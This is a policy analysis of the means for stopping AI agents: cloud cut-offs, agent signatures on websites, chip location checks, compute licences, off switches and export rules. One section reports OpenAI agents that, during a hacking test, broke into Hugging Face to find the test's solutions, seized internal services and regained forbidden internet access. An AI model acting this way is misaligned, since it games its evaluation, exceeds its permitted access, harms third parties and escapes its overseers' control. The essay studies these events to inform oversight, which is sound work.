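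The ministry also had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not say how it would stop the work from moving to one of those, according to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. An Israeli security official told the AP that the cut-off would not damage the military's operational capabilities. The official spoke anonymously and had an obvious reason to play down the effect, but it is still reasonable to ask whether the work could move to another subscription. To stop an activity, a provider has to suspend all of a customer's accounts or recognise the same activity in another account.

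Some people worry that providers have this power at all. Lawfare argues that governments' growing reliance on technology companies has given those companies "kill switches" over state programmes, along with new responsibilities. A company that can end a surveillance programme under its own terms could also shut down a hospital system.

### Who stopped OpenAI's agents

The July 2026 incident raises the opposite problem, because the agents belonged to the company that was supposed to supervise them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents apparently concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to look for them without any person telling them to. The following dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

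| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff trace it to a test and decide that the test can continue. |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the internal package service. It rebuilds the service and resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts off their access. |
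| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the alert to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference involving the main model. |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in and to end it. Its software had flagged a pattern in its security data. It repaired the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents' last recovered action came on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems and had no means of stopping the models. Agents continued to attack OpenAI's internal network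 until 19 July.

Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, and it could have done so three weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings the company missed or did not act on. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents in late May using a shared message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant this was.

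The account of why staff let the test continue in June comes mostly from OpenAI, so it deserves some caution. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it limited their work to the events of 7 to 13 July.

Shutting the agents down also took several steps. In the first hours of 20 July, staff stopped six groups of programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down everything running that family of models, but it found another version six days later. The response also delayed its training of new frontier models. A cloud company that had to stop a customer's agents would need to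 do the same search while knowing less about what to look for, unless it shut down the whole account.

### The part played by infrastructure providers

The agents' base for the attack was an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a separate infrastructure provider. The application let anyone on the internet run code in it. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the agents had not breached the platform itself (quoted in Willison, 2026).

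Modal could have shut the application down at any time, but it would first have had to recognise an attack in an application meant to run other people's code, owned by a customer who had done nothing malicious. According to the published accounts, Hugging Face and OpenAI discovered the agents. Hugging Face later recovered logs from the machine and used them to reconstruct what the agents had done.

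OpenAI's research network also relied partly on public-cloud services, so an outside company could have disconnected at least some of it. But from bills and traffic, that company would have seen a well-known customer running large AI jobs, as it did every day. OpenAI credits its own alerts and staff with the shutdown. An infrastructure provider could have been a second way to stop the agents if somebody with better information had asked it to, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew which customer to ask about until the attack was over.

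The same problem may arise again. *More agents go rogue* (Hof, 2026) reports that in September a researcher linked a group of agents, at least two of them OpenAI's, to intrusions at a government agency and other organisations.

OpenAI now wants its monitoring software to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

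An hour would probably be fast enough to limit an attack like the one in July, in which the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to broad control of several clusters. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and the monitoring depends on reading what the models write as they reason, which a company that only rents out the machines could not do.

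### Websites and networks as a fallback

An agent on private hardware still has to contact other people's systems to book a flight, move money or attack a company, and the owners of those systems can refuse it. Hugging Face did so in July when it cut the agents' access and replaced their credentials, without needing to know where the models were running.

It is harder for a website to refuse agents when it can't tell them from people. Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for agents, and digital signatures make these hard to forge. The agent signs each request with its operator's private key, much as a chip signs an attestation report. The website, or a network company that handles its traffic, checks the signature and admits the agent, limits it to certain pages, or turns it away.

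Cloudflare, a network company that carries traffic for many websites, began supporting such signatures in 2025 under the name Web Bot Auth. The check takes very little time and works the same way whether the agent runs on a managed service, a rented server or a home computer. A website that receives a complaint can block one operator without blocking the others.

A signature shows which key signed a request, not what the agent intends. The credentials that OpenAI's agents used in July were genuine, and a stolen signing key would look equally genuine. An agent can also leave out the signature and pose as a person. To catch such agents, a website has to treat every unsigned visitor with suspicion, which inconveniences human customers and may block harmless programs, such as tools for disabled users or web archiving. Small developers would also depend on a few network companies to recognise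 their keys.

Companies that run agents can buy similar controls for their own systems. Hof links to several products that security companies announced in September 2026, including a kill switch from Exaforce and an Okta gateway that agents' traffic passes through. A business can use these to contain its own agents, but they don't contain the agents of an outsider who hasn't installed them.

Requiring signatures is most practical where mistakes are expensive and visitors already expect to identify themselves. A bank that admits only agents that sign their requests could also set a daily limit for each agent and revoke its access within seconds, even if the agent's model ran on a gaming graphics card in the customer's home.

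## Controls built into AI chips

An agent running on its owner's hardware has no cloud provider, but it still needs chips, and very few companies can make them. Some researchers propose hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions secured in a chip or server that report on or limit its use. O'Gara and colleagues discuss four: signed measurements of a chip's work, location checks, limits on linking chips together, and licences that a chip needs to run. Their report came out of a 2024 workshop and recommends aiming these mechanisms at the handful of frontier developers, not at the many start-ups and academics who also use AI hardware. But a harmful agent may need no more hardware than a start-up has, so a mechanism that works well against secret training can still miss that agent.

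### Locating a chip by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be close to the sender. A location check uses this fact as follows:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message.
2. The chip signs the message with a private key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.
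4. The server converts the time into the greatest possible distance.

The signal has to travel both ways, so

distance ≤ speed × round-trip time / 2.

Light covers 300,000 km a second in a vacuum. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which gives a limit of about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because some radio links are faster than fibre.

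Suppose an exporter reports that a chip is in Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 ms. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 ms, the chip can't be in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network or a deliberate delay could also explain it. The owner can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a version that uses several servers around the world. The chip must then be within range of all of them, which narrows down its position.

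Relaying traffic through a permitted country defeats many country blocks but not this check, because the detour only delays the chip's answer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds signal delay harder to fake than GPS. It is much less precise than GPS, but precise enough to help enforce export controls. Each unexplained millisecond can add as much as 150 km to the chip's possible distance from the server, and Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so the method would work badly near some borders. Anyone who extracted the private key from a smuggled chip could also pass the check by putting the key in a computer near the server.

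The method is cheap because, according to IAPS, it could be done with software alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same study's estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found the method cheaper than inspecting buildings or collecting sworn statements from companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

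Nvidia already has a tool that can do something similar, called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centres. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese summary of reporting by *The Register*, the software collects each chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay. The chip signs this data with a certificate that Nvidia installed during manufacture, and the software sends the signed data to Nvidia's servers.

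These reports give Nvidia information about chips it has already sold. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relied on similar readings, so Nvidia could perhaps use the reports to recognise training as well, though probably not agents.

### What a location reveals about agents

Location checks are most useful for finding hardware that nobody supervises. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If a chip stops responding, or its responses no longer match its registered address, investigators at least know which sale to look into. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the method could help regulators send their few inspectors where something looks wrong.

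A chip's location doesn't show who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American cloud company's regional customers or belong to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The second is realistic because some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports. Location checks would not flag the agents these companies run on rented chips.

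Agents can also act far from the chips they run on. A model running in Singapore can book a German flight for a user in Brazil, and the chip's location doesn't reveal the user, the airline or the purchase. It does show which country's courts and inspectors have power over the building that houses the chip. If a foreign bank complained about an agent and the cloud company could trace the agent to a particular server, the authorities would know where to send a request.

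### How a compute licence works

A compute licence is a signed permit that a chip needs in order to run at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues call the idea offline licensing, because the chip can check the permit without contacting anyone. The designs differ in detail but follow the same steps:

1. An authority, such as a regulator, writes a permit with a budget of operations, an expiry date or both, and signs it with its private key.
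2. The owner loads the permit onto the chip, which checks the signature with a public key stored in its circuits.
3. A meter on the chip subtracts the work it does from the budget.
4. When the budget or the term runs out, the chip slows down or stops.
5. The owner applies for a new permit, and the authority can ask questions before it signs.

The meter is the difficult part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to build one. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, which a chip maker could adapt at low cost. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and software can access them through the chip's firmware, so a dishonest owner might falsify the count.

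The second way is to spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. In a design by James Petrie, each block controls an essential piece of circuitry and counts down its own allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block cuts off that circuitry and the chip begins to make errors. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have enough room for protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

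The third design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case with the AI chip. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, which can count operations and enforce rules. One sealed case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but if an attacker opens it, the whole control fails. Nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip. Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for cooperative companies and reserving the sealed processor for agreements between countries that distrust each other.

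A budget that prevents frontier training still leaves room for a huge number of agents. Take the model from the earlier estimate, which needs 98 billion operations per token, and an agent that writes 50 tokens a second. In 30 days the agent uses

50 × 98 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

A licence for 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's training threshold for systemic risk, would cover more than 750,000 such agents for a month. This estimate excludes the operations used to read input, but even with those included, the number of agents would still be very large.

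The penalty for an expired licence has the same problem. In one design from the research organisation RAND, the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would ruin a training run, but if output fell in proportion, the eight-chip server in the estimate would still generate about 160 tokens a second, enough for three agents.

### Why a chip can cap agents but not judge them

If one user asks an agent to send 500 euros to a landlord, and another user's agent sends 500 euros to a swindler, the model uses the same parameters and does about the same number of multiplications in both cases. Only the values of the numbers differ. To distinguish the two payments, a meter would have to turn those values back into text. It would also need information about what the banking tool does with the text and who owns the account, and the owner's identity isn't in the data centre.

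A guarantee processor handles all the data that enters or leaves the chip, so in principle it could also run a program that reads the text and blocks some of it. This would be the same kind of content filter that managed services already use, and it would make the same mistakes. It would also read the private data of people who chose their own hardware to avoid having it read.

Counting does limit how much agents can do in total. If a licence covers ten agents for 30 days and they copy themselves until there are 100, the budget runs out in about three days. This would protect against agents that spread out of control, provided that every chip they can reach has a meter.

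It would do very little against an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If each of the 17,600 recovered actions took 1,000 tokens to write, an eight-chip server producing 16,000 tokens a second could write them all in 18 minutes. Even if the real attack took ten times as much work, it would have used only three hours of one server's budget.

### A licence designed for agents

Most licensing proposals are about training. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) applies licensing to agents already in use. It proposes two loops, running at different speeds, to decide who may operate an agent, for how long and at what scale.

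The slow loop decides whether the agent gets a licence for the next period. People affected by the agent receive an allowance of a special currency, which they can spend on authorising the agent or on stopping it. The system adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so many small contributions count for more than a single large one of the same total. If five supporters give 4 units each, their side scores (5 × √4)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 units scores (√36)² = 36. The supporters lead by 64 although they spent only 20 units, and the agent gets its licence if that lead is above the required margin.

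A larger lead releases more computing power, up to a ceiling:

budget = min(safety ceiling, amount earned by net support).

Outside safety tests set a limit that no amount of support can raise. An agent that is already running needs a smaller lead to continue than a new one needs to start, so it doesn't switch on and off with every small change in opinion. The result is a signed licence that names the model, the budget, the start and end dates, and the applicable policy.

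The fast loop runs on the chip. Each time the model runs, a local meter compares the work with the remaining budget and stops the agent when the budget or term runs out. The chip doesn't have to wait for the authority to respond, so a network failure doesn't interrupt the agent.

Chandra and colleagues point out that the budget must be in a unit the hardware can measure, because attestation covers only metered quantities. They list operations, tokens, running time and tool calls as units. A meter in the chip probably couldn't count tool calls, since a tool call is just text. Trusted software, such as the orchestrator in Omega, would have to count them.

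The hardware could also attest which model ran and whether it stayed inside an approved environment, but not whether the agent harmed anybody. The proposal leaves that question to audits or a court-like process with a right of appeal. If a finding of harm stands, the deployer pays from a deposit. In return, a deployer that stays within its licence owes no more than the deposit.

According to Chandra and colleagues, the scheme suits only agents whose activity grows with computing power and whose effects are reversible and fall on a definable group of people. An agent that allocates electricity on a local grid fits well. Weapons don't, because their harm may be irreversible, and neither do personal assistants, because they serve one person. The paper doesn't resolve how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on its licence.

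*Resourced Authority* presents a mathematical model and doesn't report a trial with voters or chips. The paper says engineers are now prototyping hardware licensing, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

### Off switches

A remote off switch would let someone other than the owner disable a chip. If the switch depended on a command sent over the internet, the owner could disconnect the chip and keep using it offline. Most designs therefore make the chip stop working unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. An authority could withhold renewal from a smuggled chip, and "region locking" would disable any chip that can't prove it is in a permitted place.

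The length of each permission determines how quickly the switch works. With weekly renewals, the chips behind the July attack would probably have kept running until the attack was over. Hourly renewals could have stopped them, but only if the licensing authority had known in time which chips to refuse. With hourly renewals, a fault at the authority would also shut down hospitals and banks within the hour. Chandra and colleagues prefer a pause followed by a review to an instant kill switch, partly because someone could abuse the switch.

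The authority to disable chips could also cause trouble between countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this political objection more serious than the technical one, because a few chip-producing countries, mainly the United States, would gain power over everyone else's data centres. Petrie and others have suggested requiring several governments to agree before chips can be disabled, but nobody has worked out the details.

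### Tampering by the owner

The people a licence is meant to restrain have the chip on their premises, so they can try to break the control. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for software flaws, and existing protections such as signed firmware can stop much of this. Well-funded groups could measure a chip's power use to steal its keys, or disturb its voltage as it checks a licence. A state could cut into the chip and edit its circuits.

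Editing circuits is so slow that even a state could hardly do it to thousands of chips. Ansari therefore argues that controls don't need to be unbreakable. For the first two kinds of attacker, breaking a control only has to cost more than obeying it. For states, the chip should keep traces of the attack that an inspector can find later, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of tampering.

The argument works better for training than for agents. Someone who wants to train a frontier model in secret has to alter tens of thousands of chips, whereas eight altered chips can run tens of agents. An inspector who samples 300 chips from a stock of 100,000 would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding at least one of those eight.

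### Limits on linking chips

Frontier training needs fast connections between large numbers of chips, so chip makers could prevent it by limiting those connections. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In the "fixed set" version, the maker authorises a group of chips, known as a pod, to exchange data at full speed, and allows only slow links to anything outside it. In the "adjustable cap" version, chips identify one another cryptographically and do not join clusters above a size limit, which a regulator can change. Replacing broken chips would be a problem for fixed pods, because chips in large clusters fail regularly.

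An owner could try to get around either limit by routing data through the servers' main processors. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a few compromised devices could act as a bridge between pods, so an attacker wouldn't have to break every chip. New training methods may make the limits obsolete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

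Agents hardly need these connections. One proposal would limit traffic outside the pod to 1 GB per second. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 200 bytes per second, so the permitted link could carry the output of five million such agents.

A limit on the size of the pod would affect agents more. A 525 GB model doesn't fit on four H100s, which have 320 GB of memory in total. But a limit that small would also stop every ordinary business from running a large model efficiently, and people could still run agents on smaller models.

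### Which functions exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. The ratings come from published literature, not from tests. "Deployable" means a production system or working prototype exists, "near-term" means the remaining work is ordinary engineering, and "needs research" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Some mechanisms appear twice because one version is further along than another.

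| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable | Billing records; workload classification; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Cut-offs by cloud companies; export controls; licensing based on reports |
| Near-term | Workload classification that resists disguise; know-your-customer checks; location by software; chip register | Attestation with existing commercial technology | Limits on cluster size outside the chip; controls on chipmaking supplies |
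| Needs research | Metering on the chip | Attestation of whole workloads; proof of how a model was trained; guarantee processors; attestation that resists states | Off switches; remote disablement; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that several parties must approve | Limits on linking inside the chip; political agreement on remote disablement |

All eight mechanisms in the top row work without a new control inside the chip. Most of the built-in mechanisms still need research. Ansari also notes that metering and off switches, which would matter most for an international treaty, are among the least developed.

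Companies already ship some chip controls, while others run only as prototypes or exist only as designs. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says prototypes of these checks run on H100 chips.

| Function | Shipped | Prototype | Design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key and attestation | H100 and some other accelerators | | Versions that resist a state with physical access |
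| Location by signal delay | Rough estimates from Nvidia's software | Dedicated checks on H100s | Versions with strong protection against tampering |
| Counting operations | H100, but not secure against the owner | | Secure meters |
| Licences | Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra features of Intel processors | | Licences that limit how much an AI chip computes |
| Off switches | None in Nvidia's chips, according to Nvidia | | Security blocks and guarantee processors |
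| Limits on linking chips | Fast links within a pod, without an enforced limit | | Fixed pods and adjustable caps |

Intel's product shows that customers will accept a chip that checks a licence before unlocking a function, but not that a licence can stop an owner who wants to break it, because most of Intel's customers would lose money if they broke the licence and voided their support contracts.

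### How long older chips would lack them

Even if chip makers began work on secure meters and licences now, most chips would lack them for years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work started in January 2027, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

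The older chips would be a shrinking share of the total, since the world's stock is growing fast. The share matters for training, because a few old chips can't compete with a modern cluster, but the absolute number matters more for agents. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2025. If a tenth of them still worked in the 2030s and performed like the H200 in Nvidia's benchmark, they could run about 2.8 million coding agents on a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gaming cards would add to that number unless makers put the controls into them too.

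Functions that need only software can be deployed much sooner than those that need new hardware. A chip that already has an identity key, like the H100, can take part in location checks after an update. But the owner has to install the update, and a smuggler has a strong incentive not to.

Ansari also warns that the delay could weaken a mandate, which works only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those companies, and by the time secure meters are ready, buyers may be able to choose chips without meters.

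### The dispute over feasibility and safety

Public debate often confuses reporting a chip's location with switching the chip off. Nvidia has changed its position on location reporting, but so far not on switching chips off.

In 2025 Nvidia denied Chinese claims that its chips contained kill switches or back doors, which are hidden ways around a system's security, saying "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). Its chief security officer added in August that such features "would be a gift to hackers". Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which passes on a report by the news outlet Semafor, quotes that statement. It also cites former congressional staff, who said Nvidia had told Congress that locating its chips would require entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fake the results. Nvidia's lobbyists also warned that tracking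 would make the chips less secure.

The security argument against off switches is strong. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key, or found a flaw in the circuit that checks it, might be able to disable a large part of the world's AI hardware. Supporters of guarantee processors recommend open-source security components that anyone can inspect. This answers the complaint about secrecy, but a thief could still misuse the key. A location check is less dangerous because it can't stop the chip. Its main risks are flaws in the added software and leaks of information about customers' data centres.

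There is less support for the claim that location checks would need new technology. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed chips, said that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent experts agreed. Tom's Hardware's *US senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* notes that Nvidia has also acknowledged it can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its messages.

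The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks. In March 2026 the association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that Nvidia had called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". The fund also objected that trade groups wanted the checks proven at global scale before any rule took effect, while opposing the deployment that could prove them.

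On 12 November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* published an interview in which Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, described his private talks with Nvidia. He said that when they discussed technical safeguards, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia never put this in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster's account is weak evidence because it is one side's memory of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass.

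Nvidia's own decision less than three weeks later is better evidence. On 30 November it announced that some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure, but it is unlikely to have chosen a tool it thought couldn't work. The industry association still has a point about testing, because results from 100,000 chips whose owners installed the software don't show how well it works against smugglers.

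Trade groups also argue that mandatory tracking would discourage exports and give Chinese competitors part of the world market, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. They have a commercial interest in making this argument, but if they are right, more agents would run on chips that no American company could locate or license.

Foster's current bill would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it, according to Infobae. In 2027, he plans to propose requiring a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. That would be a form of off switch, so Nvidia's warning about hackers would apply to it much more than to location checks.

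## What the law requires of cloud providers and chip makers

Foster's plan for chip licences is still only a plan, but cloud companies and chip sellers already have some legal duties. These duties can depend on who the customer is, how much computing power they use, or what an agent does. The table shows what triggers the main American and European measures, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What triggers a duty |
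|---|---|---|
| Identity checks under a 2021 executive order | Proposed in 2024 | A foreign customer; for one type of report, a large training run |
| Computing-cluster clause of California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Use of enough compute to train a very large model |
| Commerce Department's rule on remote access | In force since 19 November 2026 | A customer with ties to a listed country and access to more than 12 million TPP |
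| Chip Security Act | Before Congress | Sending an advanced chip abroad |
| EU AI Act; frontier AI laws in California and New York | Law, with some parts still to take effect | Developing, offering or using AI; some incidents involving a model's conduct |

An AI system's conduct can create a duty only under the laws in the last row, and those laws place no duties on compute providers as such.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

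On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was aimed at hackers who rented American servers for an attack and moved on before investigators could identify them.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out large amounts of compute should have to know who their customers are, as banks do. These companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The amount of compute that triggers these duties would change over time, so that the rules applied to frontier AI development but not to ordinary customers. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over limits on chip sales, because a provider can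 suspend access to rented compute at any time.

Later in 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI called for reports on foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a single rule to carry out both orders. It would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to identify each account's ultimate owners and make their foreign resellers run the same checks.

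The identity checks had no minimum size, so they would have covered a foreigner who rented one server to run ten agents. The AI reports covered only training, so a customer could have run any number of agents without triggering one. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left the 2021 order in place, but it only tells the department to write rules and doesn't oblige cloud companies to check anyone.

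California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, whose clause on computing clusters covered American customers too. A cluster's operator would have had to record a customer's identity and business purpose, and assess whether the customer planned to train a model covered by the bill, if the customer used enough compute to do so. That generally meant more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million.

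The bill would also have required the operator to be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly, whether they were training models or running them. This duty could have applied to agents, but only to the largest fleets, because the bill defined a cluster as linked machines with a capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

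### How renting chips abroad became a gap

Under US export law, sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

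These controls clearly covered deliveries, but it was less clear whether they covered rentals. As a result, Chinese companies that could no longer buy the most advanced chips rented time on them in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of the world's largest importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

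A company that wants to run agents loses little by renting chips instead of buying them, since it needs only the model's output. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made screening of remote users a condition for licences to sell certain chips to China. But a Chinese company could still rent better chips in Malaysia.

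### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. Following an executive order, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of AI.

The rule concerns companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or an embargoed country. The Vanguard USA (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The new control works as follows:

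1. A supplier that wants to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre must find out whether the data centre gives any such company access to more than 12 million TPP, or will do so. TPP, or Total Processing Performance, is BIS's measure of chip speed.
2. The supplier asks for records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
3. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use. The supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything.
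4. If access will exceed the threshold, the supplier needs a licence. BIS decides each application individually.
5. If a data centre raises a listed-country company's access above the threshold after the chips arrive, it needs a licence too, even if it had no part in importing them.

The fifth step makes the rule cover cloud services as well as shipments. A Malaysian cloud company that bought its chips lawfully in 2025 can come under the rule by signing a contract with a Chinese customer, even though no chips move. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

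Data centres that already serve such customers need a licence by 17 February 2027 if they provide a "significant volume" of compute, and a pending application is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind.

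Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt if the supplier reports every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The reports give the US government part of the chip register that Sastry and colleagues discussed, but only for American companies' data centres in these five countries.

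The rule requires customer identity checks at some foreign data centres, like those the 2024 proposal would have required of American cloud companies. It doesn't cover chips that were never exported, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it. The 2024 proposal would have required an identity check on that company.

### The threshold in agents

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The threshold then equals

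12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA repeats TechCrunch's rounder figure of about 750 H100s or H200s, which would fill 94 eight-chip servers. If each server handles 10 to 40 agents, which is roughly what older servers handle when running a very large model, a company could run about 900 to 3,800 agents at once without exceeding the threshold.

Newer chips raise this number because TPP measures arithmetic, while memory usually limits how many agents a server can hold. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, a TPP of about 60,000, so 200 of these chips reach the threshold. By Nvidia's benchmark figures, they could run 11,500 coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 1,050 on 750 H200s. If the threshold stays at 12 million TPP, it will therefore allow more agents as memory and software improve.

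The same amount of compute is a severe limit on training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (750 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or just over a year, to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and observes that the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era rule that BIS never enforced and has now repealed, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence as a small order. It is low for a company that wants to train a model, but a thousand agents are a large workforce.

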